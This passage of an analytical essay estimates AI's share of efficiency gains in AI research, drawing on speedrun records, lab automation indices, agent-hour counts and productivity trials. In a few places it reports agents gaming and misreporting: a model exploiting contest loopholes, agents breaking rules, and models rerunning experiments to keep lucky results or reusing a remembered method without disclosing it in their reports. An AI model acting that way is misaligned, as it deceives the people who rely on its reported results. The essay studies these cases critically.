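METR graded all four of the agents' records as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four randomly chosen recent human records would look much the same. Even if agents invented things as often as everyone else did after January 2025, there would be a 20% chance (0.67⁴) that none of the four records was an invention. METR also doesn't know how much computation the agents used, how many of their attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

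### AI's share of the speedrun

AI systems account for 4 of the 77 records, or 5%. Their share of the total speedup is harder to establish. Wizwand's *Training Speed Optimization on NanoGPT Speedrun (record)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists speedups of 1.3 for Hiverge, 0.9 for Locus and 1.6 for Aster. These are presumably seconds or percentages, since a factor of 0.9 would be a slowdown. Either way, the three records add up to a log gain of 0.02 to 0.045. If Station's record was as large as the average one since January 2025 (0.014), the four records make up about 0.05 of the total log gain of 3.45, or 1.5%.

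That estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but not by a factor of ten. In a later note on the speedrun, METR (2026) found that no record since January 2025 had improved the time by more than 8%. Four records of that size would put AI's share of the total at just under 10%.

In June 2026, an automated research system built by the company Recursive cut the record time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The log gain of 0.028 is twice that of a typical recent record. The table counts this as AI's fifth record and gives AI full credit for all five.

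| Period | Total log gain | AI's log gain | Share by size | Share by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2026 | 3.45 | 0.05 | 1.5% | 5% |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 7% | 7% |
| May 2024 to June 2026 | 3.55 | 0.08 | 2% | About 6% |
| March to June 2026 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 28% | 20% or less |

The choice of period affects the result more than anything else. People made the large early gains before any agent had set a record, mostly by catching up with the literature. Over the whole contest, the library switch in record 12 contributed seven times as much as the first four AI records. From January 2025 the two ways of counting agree, so an AI record has been worth about as much as a human one. The 28% depends on a single result and could easily have been zero.

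Comparing times across the list also requires some care. The organisers timed record 21 at 2.933 minutes, but the same code took 3.014 minutes after they changed the rules and updated the software. The difference is a log gain of −0.03, which is unrelated to any discovery but more than half the size of the first four AI records' combined gain.

AI's share probably differs a lot between infrastructure and algorithmic gains. Locus and Aster both improved kernels, for a combined log gain of about 0.025. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, estimates that all the changes that left the number of operations alone made training in the contest 1.1× faster, a log gain of 0.095. On these figures, AI found about a quarter of the infrastructure gains and 1% of the algorithmic ones. The quarter is probably too high, because the 1.1× seems too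 low. It depends on AI tools' estimates of how many operations each record used, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes a saving of about 9 seconds to six engineering changes from the second half of 2025, which is more than half of the estimated infrastructure gain.

### Contests where people had done less

Agents have made larger gains on newer targets. Karpathy's nanochat project has its own records for how quickly eight H100s can train a model that beats the largest GPT-2. nanochat's *Leaderboard* scores the models on 22 tests instead of on loss. In March 2026 Karpathy had a coding agent try changes to a small model's training code, a set-up he called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The changes also worked on a somewhat larger model. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports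 that they cut nanochat's time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, but that some gains from one session didn't replicate in the next.

The log gain was 0.115, more than all five AI records in the speedrun combined. It came from 20 small changes averaging about 0.6% each, less than half of a typical speedrun record. Only 3% of the experiments produced an improvement. Under the proposer rule, the agent gets all the credit for these changes. Karpathy built the set-up and chose what to optimise, so he would get some credit under a rule that weighs each stage.

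Recursive also entered its system in a related contest to train the best small model on a small computing budget. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that the system could reach the previous best loss 1.3 times as fast. In the speedrun, the same system gained a factor of 1.03. Most of the difference probably comes from the records it had to beat. The small-budget record came from a community running autoresearch, which was only a few months old, while people had been working on the speedrun for two years.

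*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt at a third contest, which is to train a model to recognise small images as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Anthropic's newer model Fable reached 1.828 seconds, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules, sometimes knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to find out how much of the speedup was real. Fable started from code by Hiverge, so some of what it improved on may have been another agent's work.

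### Hidden budgets and hidden help

The computation behind the first four AI speedrun records is unknown, but other teams have published theirs. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by Codex and Claude Code on a separate track of the contest. Contestants on this track may change only the optimiser and related settings, and aim to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Claude reached it in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990, a log gain of 0.02.

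The two agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. At $3.44 an hour, a 2024 price for the older H100, that time would cost about $48,000, although Prime Intellect used chips that were otherwise idle. People intervened about 100 times, usually to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent broke the rules or focused too much on one method.

Most of the ideas came from humans too. Claude built its winning entry around methods that other contestants had just published, and it found one of the most important only because a restart made it look at the latest submissions. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with something new, they couldn't improve on the baseline. Claude would get credit for the whole 0.02 in a list of records, but much less under a rule that gives half the credit to whoever had the idea.

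AI may also have helped with records credited to people. METR counted a record as AI's only if the official history names an agent, so a record by someone who had a chatbot write the code or suggest the idea counts as human. The 1.5% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on AI's share.

In a later note (July 2026), METR avoided these problems by running the agents itself. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and had them work alone, starting from record 78. To compare them with people, METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% of speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

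METR then calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would achieve as much as the agent. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The two oldest models had horizons of about zero, because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the runs. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 when people do the work, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

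Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% and 50% of those gains, respectively, which is less than one average human record for each agent. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The human contestants also used computation far more sparingly. The two whom METR interviewed had set 25 records between them and spent $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips in total, while experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. One of the two said the bottleneck was ideas, not computation.

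### Looking for what people had already found

Another way to compare agents with people is to hide a human discovery and see how much of it an agent can recover. However, the model may have already read about the discovery. In trial runs from record 12, METR found that Opus 4.7 had written that it would apply "known speedrun improvements", and discarded the results.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models in August 2026, again on the optimiser track but without internet access. The models started from 3,290 steps, which people had already cut to 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days on eight chips, or 80% of the human improvement on a log scale. GPT-5.5, which had been near the top a few months earlier, achieved only 7%. Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times and continued only the most promising attempt,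 so these results are best cases.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same ideas, which resemble published ones, and the better models were just better at running experiments. They repeated borderline tests, returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier set-up, and removed changes that no longer helped. Progress has been much slower on the main track, where contestants can change almost everything. Prime Intellect cites a test by Intology in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

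Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a stricter test because it requires a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The hidden discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, and had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results.

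Fable 5 found nothing that helped. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. But its version trained much more slowly, and achieved 15% at equal training time. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report barely mentioned the reruns. A company that filled its register from agents' own reports would have recorded two discoveries, even though Fable 5's gave no improvement.

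Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match its result, so lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, though its output did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 started to build the method but stopped after a few bad experiments.

The 15% may still be unfair to the agents. Owen and Bye compared them with a published success, and many human projects of the same size must end with nothing to publish. The expected gain from giving a human team 3,000 hours of chip time is surely lower than SDPO's, perhaps much lower. A fairer test would give several human teams the same problem before anyone knew that it had a good solution. Owen and Bye's result also rests on only one hidden discovery and two models that hadn't seen it, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on other problems.

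### Choosing the next step

A test at Anthropic has the opposite bias. The company picked 129 moments when its researchers took an unhelpful direction in Claude Code sessions from early 2026. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

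Anthropic says this isn't a fair comparison with people, since it chose moments when the researchers were wrong. A suggestion can win just by differing from a choice that the judge knows failed. As a check, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two results can be combined if one knows how often researchers go wrong. If a fraction p of all decisions are like the first set and the rest are like the second, the model's overall rate is:

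0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

If researchers go wrong on 10% of decisions, the model beats them on 24% of decisions. For the model to beat them half the time, they would have to go wrong on 68%, which seems implausible for Anthropic's researchers. Letting the model overrule them would therefore do more harm than good. It could still help a lot as a second opinion, provided the researchers can recognise a better suggestion.

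The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number because both models were tested on the same moments. But the rise is only 13 points, and each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. These figures don't measure efficiency, since a good next step might lead to a faster training run or just to the cause of a crash.

### From small models to frontier training

Some speedrun discoveries have been useful for training frontier models. For example, developers used Muon, which came out of the contest, to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Humans discovered Muon, and METR knows of no comparable discovery among the four records set by AI.

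Gains in the contest shrink somewhat as models grow. In October 2024 contestants scaled up the speedrun code to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576. That is a 2.5-fold improvement, compared with 3.4 to 3.8-fold for the same code on the small model. About 70% of the log gain therefore remained when the model was twelve times larger, though the two figures use different tests. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger again. Jordan thinks some of the tricks won't scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network.

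Agents may be more prone than people to finding gains that don't carry over to other models. The speedrun's maintainer said that the changes METR's agents made were less useful for other models than what people usually submit. Hundreds of quick trials against a single score would tend to produce settings tuned to one model at one size. If agents are more prone to this, AI's share of the speedrun's gains overstates its share of the gains that would carry over.

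Karpathy's agent needed 700 experiments to find 20 small improvements, which was feasible because each one was short. METR points out that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computation before it can tell whether a new pre-training method works on a frontier model. No company will let an agent run 700 tests at that price. Work on inference and post-training is often much cheaper to check, so agents' results in these contests are probably a better guide to what they could find in those areas than in pre-training.

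## What companies report about how much of the research work AI does

Speed contests use small models, and only the companies that train frontier models know who finds the improvements to those larger models. These companies have mostly published figures on how much of their research work AI does, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave new ones in 2026. Converting any of these figures into AI's share of efficiency gains requires extra assumptions, some much more plausible than others.

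### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A company needs a list of what its researchers do before it can say that AI does a quarter of its research. Economists who study automation usually take such lists from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why this doesn't work for AI research. The closest job is "computer and information research scientist", and the first task listed for it is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

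Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results and communicating them. "Running things" includes watching training runs, keeping the chips working and keeping the service reliable for users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI might automate the parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions in work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe.

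It then rated each task by how far current AI automates it:

| Level | Name | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | Helps now and then with looking things up or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
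| 4 | Leads | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The scale measures how much people still have to do, not what the task achieved or whose idea it was. An agent that builds and tests a researcher's idea may well reach level 4 and still get no credit under the proposer rule.

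Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also points out that some tasks may disappear. For example, AI systems might never need to write a memo with the key takeaways if they can share them in other ways. And if AI makes progress by routes that don't resemble human research, a list of human tasks would capture none of it.

### Anthropic's automation index

Three months later, Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to rate its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measurements for the public. The other two cover the oversight of agents and the use of computing power.

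IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. The 378 most specific categories are the actual kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

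The share of the work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and then 26% in August. Claude did none of the work at level 5. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

The rise from 1% to 26% looks dramatic partly because the index counts only work rated level 4 or higher. If a quarter of the work moved from level 3 to level 4 and nothing else changed, the index would rise by 25 percentage points, but the average rating would rise by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5. That change may still be important, since at level 4 people stop making the decisions and start supervising.

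Combining 378 ratings into one number also requires a weight for each kind of task. With equal weights, 26% would mean about 98 of the 378 kinds of task. If frequent tasks get more weight, routine work like checking on training runs dominates, while choosing the next architecture hardly counts because it happens rarely. If tasks are weighted by staff hours, a task loses weight as soon as Claude takes it over. For the index to measure AI's share of efficiency gains, Anthropic would have to weight each kind of task by the gains it produced, which would require a register of improvements.

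#### How far to trust the ratings

Claude's ratings of Claude could be biased. Anthropic compared them with ratings by its staff and found exact agreement 59% of the time, and agreement to within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members who rated the same work agreed exactly only 35% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the scale itself.

The 97% is less impressive than it sounds because most of the work is at one level. If over 90% was at level 3 or above in August and 26% was at level 4, then about 65% was at level 3. Assuming the tasks in the check were spread across the levels roughly as in the whole index, someone who rated every task 3 without looking at it would match Claude's ratings about 65% of the time and almost never be off by more than one level.

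An error of one level can also change the estimate substantially. If a fifth of the work rated level 3 belongs at level 4, Claude leads 39% of the work instead of 26%. If half of the work rated level 4 belongs at level 3, it leads 13%. The trend is probably more reliable than any single month's figure, as long as the same Claude model does all the rating. A newer model might rate the same work higher, either because it applies the scale more loosely or because it is better at identifying what AI did.

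Outside checks would help, and Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have. But readers may still not see much of what the evaluators find. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's assessment of acceleration at the company, saying it could help other AI developers.

### Converting a share of tasks into a share of gains

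Even a perfect index would need one more number before it said anything about efficiency. Suppose AI leads a fraction a of all tasks, and whoever led a task gets the credit for any gain that came from it. Let r be the average log gain from a task that people led, divided by the average log gain from a task that AI led. Then:

AI's share of gains = a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × r)

The two shares are equal only if r = 1, meaning that tasks led by people and tasks led by AI are worth the same on average. Nobody has published an estimate of r, and it makes an enormous difference:

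| Share of tasks AI leads | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 41% | 26% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 47% | 8% |

There is some reason to expect r to be above 1 and to rise over time. Companies hand over routine work to AI first, so people keep the tasks where good decisions matter most. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If r went from 1 to 10 while AI's share of tasks went from 1% to 26%, AI's share of gains would rise only from 1% to 3%.

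However, r could be below 1 in some places. People at an AI company also write status updates and attend budget meetings, which doesn't make models more efficient. An agent that spends all day testing kernels might well produce more efficiency per task than the average researcher.

### OpenAI's agent hours

OpenAI measures inputs instead of rating tasks. It adds up the running time of all the coding agents in its research organisation and divides the total by eight hours to get agent-workdays. Before June 2026, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

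The 3.1 figure measures how long AI agents run, including any time they spend repeating a failed approach. If a researcher starts four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer, the running time of all four counts. Fortune (2026) reported the figure as agents producing more than three days of "research output" for every day that people work. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) distinguishes more carefully between running time and output.

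Agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%. AI's share of efficiency gains would also be 76% only if an hour of an agent's time produced as much gain as an hour of a researcher's. If a researcher's hour produces ten times as much, AI's share falls to 24%.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for Anthropic, where interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August. This does not show that Anthropic is twice as automated as OpenAI, because Anthropic's figure counts the hours of employees such as sales and legal staff, while OpenAI's covers the research organisation. The two companies may also count an agent's time differently.

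Wilmers and colleagues also found that human attention has become the bottleneck, so more agent hours may not bring many more discoveries. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, and staff now build tools to keep track of what the agents are doing. An agent may find a real improvement that nobody reads about, and a gain that the company never adopts doesn't count towards the share.

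Use also varies widely between researchers. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 by November. A total for the whole organisation may therefore mostly reflect the work of a minority of its researchers.

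#### What the agents spend their words on

Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, has much the same problem as counting hours. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, presumably without a matching increase in discoveries that make models cheaper to train.

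OpenAI sorted the tokens its researchers used into Epoch AI's six categories. In January 2026, most of the tokens went into research and infrastructure code. By August, usage had grown in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total.

The token count is poor evidence that AI has little to do with choosing research directions, though that could be true. The instruction "Train the next model on twice as much code" is nine words long, and carrying it out may take millions. Even if an agent made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would probably still be a small part of its output.

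The growth in technical help shows how AI can do valuable work without discovering any efficiency gains. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents now answer many of those questions, which surely saves people time but would not appear in a register of improvements.

### How often agents succeed on their own

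OpenAI's other main measure, which is closer to output, is the share of research tasks its agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

These figures are estimates by another AI system. OpenAI's September report describes an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that reviews researchers' sessions with their coding agents. It estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, looks for evidence of how the task turned out, and checks whether anyone had to step in. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and doesn't plot points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

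Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes could distort the reported success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can't classify the outcome of 40 out of 100 sessions, and agents succeeded in 46% of the other 60, or about 28 sessions. The true success rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all 40 unclear sessions failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. Research tasks with unclear outcomes probably also differ in kind from those with clear ones, since it is easier to see whether a bug is fixed than whether an idea was any good.

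A success rate also covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure AI's share of the work. If researchers hand over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and the agents finish 46% of those alone, AI does 23% of all tasks of that length unaided. Selection can raise the success rate as researchers learn what agents are good at, then lower it as they hand over harder problems.

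From January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This fits with OpenAI's claim that it now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. The count doesn't measure how much each intervention contributed, since "carry on" and "you're solving the wrong problem" both count as one.

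#### The tasks that agents find hardest

The variation in success rates across kinds of task is more informative about efficiency gains than the average. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code.

This pattern is poorly suited to producing a high AI share of efficiency gains. Monitoring a training run can prevent waste, but it rarely makes the next run cheaper, whereas many infrastructure gains come from inference and serving code. A company whose agents did all the monitoring but wrote none of the serving code could report a high success rate for its agents and a very low AI share of gains.

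The 25% success rate is compatible with AlphaEvolve's success at Google, because AlphaEvolve's evaluator picks out the good attempts even if most fail. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, if the tries are independent and a test can identify the success. Such a test often exists for a kernel, but it may not exist for a change that affects how a whole service handles its users' requests, and then somebody has to read all four attempts. An AI system with a low success rate can therefore still produce a large share of the gains where its attempts are easy to check.

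The success rate would track AI's share of efficiency gains only if researchers gave AI a steady, representative selection of tasks and the gains were spread evenly across them. The gains look clearly uneven, given how different monitoring code is from serving code.

### Code shares and Google's 88%

Companies have reported the share of code written by AI for longer than they have reported any of these measures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's share rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new production code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

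People misread even these simple figures. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traces a popular post's claim about 80% of Anthropic's engineers to a misreading of the company's figure, which was 80% of code.

The share of code that AI writes would equal its share of efficiency gains only if every line were worth the same and writing the code were the same as having the idea. AI's lines are probably worth less on average, because generating them takes so little effort that people ask for code they would never have bothered to write. For this reason, a writer on Redwood Research's blog guessed that AI might make engineers less than twice as productive even when it writes 90% of the code.

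In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt describes in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI made the other 12% alone. That figure is compatible with the 75% code share, which comes from a different month and measures something else. If an engineer tells an agent what to change, corrects it twice and approves the result without typing any code, the whole change counts as AI's work in the code share but is also part of the 88% that needed a person.

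If every code change produced the same log gain, and AI got credit only for changes it made alone, AI's share would be 12%. Splitting the credit for the other 88% equally between AI and engineers would raise it to 56%. Google's figure can't narrow this range because "steer or contribute" covers both writing most of a change and correcting a single detail. Some efficiency gains involve hardly any code, such as those from buying better training data.

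### A few large ideas or many small ones

All of these measures could be high in a laboratory where AI finds only a small share of the efficiency gains. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 research tasks in a year, of which AI leads 900, and adopt 22 changes. Suppose its researchers thought of two, each of which makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and AI agents found the other 20, each of which improves efficiency by 1%.

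AI led 90% of the tasks and found 20 of the 22 changes (91%). But the changes it found were small, with a combined log gain of 0.20, compared with 0.81 for the two human ideas, so AI's share of the gains is 20%. In the formula above, r is about 37.

But such ideas may be rare, and most progress may be incremental. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes day-to-day research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. If that's right, whoever takes most of the steps should make most of the progress. If the two big ideas in the example were instead roughly 80 improvements of 1% each, and AI found 90% of them, its share of the gains would match its share of the tasks.

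There is good evidence both for and against the view that efficiency progress is mostly incremental. In the NanoGPT speedrun, shallow and moderate changes produced 89% of the log gain. Much of the recent gain from better data may also have come from trial and error. But in Gundlach and colleagues' account of the 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule together contribute about 1,300×, or 72% of the total on a log scale. That figure relies on a long extrapolation, but it would still be hard to call progress in those years mostly incremental.

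Perhaps efficiency gains come from small improvements in most years, but most decades also include a large breakthrough. An index of tasks could then track AI's share of the gains quite well for a while, but be badly wrong in a year when someone discovers something as important as the transformer.

The reply also doesn't address who chooses the steps. Even if every improvement is tiny, researchers may pick the 80 things worth trying while agents carry them out. AI then gets no credit for those 80 under the proposer rule, even though the improvements are all the same size. Anthropic's view in mid-2026, as gentic.news summarises it, was that people were still better at choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach is a dead end. ZGCM-1's small team similarly rated AI's autonomy lower in design than in running experiments.

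The companies could make their figures much more informative without building a full register. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work by Epoch AI's categories, and Anthropic already rates its work on Epoch AI's scale. If each company did both, readers could see how automated deciding and designing are, separately from building, running and communicating. Claude could go from leading 26% of Anthropic's work to leading 60% just by taking over more of the building and running, which would be little evidence about who finds the efficiency gains. The same rise in deciding and designing would be far stronger evidence that AI finds them.

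## Estimating what researchers would have achieved without AI

But-for credit is the part of a gain that would disappear without AI. To calculate it for a whole laboratory, a company has to know what its researchers would have achieved in the same year without any AI, which it can't work out from counts of tasks, hours or lines of code. The cleanest way to find out is to take AI away from researchers at random and measure how much slower they work.

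### Taking AI away

In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, METR measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

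The measured slowdown is now out of date because AI tools have improved greatly since then. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is still useful, because most later estimates rely on people's beliefs.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new recruits took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

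METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and these were probably the developers who expected to gain most from it. Among participants, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

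One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. If all ten tasks are in the trial, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, so the developer is 1.9 times as fast. If the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the trial would show no effect.

It is therefore reasonable to call the result a lower bound, although it may not be one. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to record the time they spent on each task. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

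This kind of experiment gets harder as AI gets better, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. An AI company could order some of its engineers to work without AI for a month, but engineers who haven't written code by hand for a year would be slow at it. The experiment would therefore measure how much they now depend on AI, rather than what they would have achieved if they had never had it.

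### Asking people to guess

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents only have to imagine working without AI. METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent said their work would have taken three times as long without AI. The questions about value included how many months respondents would have needed to produce something equally valuable without AI, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

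Estimates of speedup are higher partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. An estimate of speedup would include all four years, even though Anthropic cites the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without AI.

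Even the answers about value are open to doubt. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical. Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The two groups were mostly different people doing different work, but the discrepancy is still a reason to doubt the survey answers.

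Anthropic's March 2026 poll asked its research staff to compare their output with the model Mythos Preview to their output with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output with the model. This is more striking because the question should exclude most of the work that staff took on only because they had AI. Anthropic thinks the median is somewhat too high because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because developers are known to overestimate such gains.

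No one knows how much Anthropic's staff overestimated their fourfold speed-up. The developers in the 2025 trial thought their tasks took 20% less time with AI when they took 19% more, an error of a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their true speed-up was about 2.7. A fourfold speed-up means taking 75% less time, so if they were instead wrong by the same number of percentage points, about 40, they took 35% less time and their speed-up was about 1.5. Anthropic's staff had much more practice with AI tools than the developers in the trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate.

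With 130 respondents, the poll was at least much larger than Anthropic's earlier surveys, which had fewer than 20. METR (2026) found that the survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small size, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Staff can overestimate what AI discovers as well as how much time it saves. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and reported in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release, that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A register of improvements filled in during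 those weeks would have overstated AI's contribution, so a company should probably wait a few months before finalising an entry.

### Working backwards from code

A company can at least count the code its people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in the years before coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the figure in a July 2026 note to estimate how much faster the company's researchers had become.

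The method uses a production function, an equation that economists use to predict output from its inputs. Here the output is research and the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas form:

research = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the part of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times as much research.

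Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, and recommends that a fuller analysis vary this value. The speed-up would be exactly 2 if coding took a third of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

The result depends surprisingly little on whether code can replace other work. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes one particular degree of replacement, while a more general form, called CES, lets it vary through a number σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it. When σ is high, a researcher can make up for less thinking by writing more code. Each value of σ implies a different explanation for the eightfold rise:

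| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
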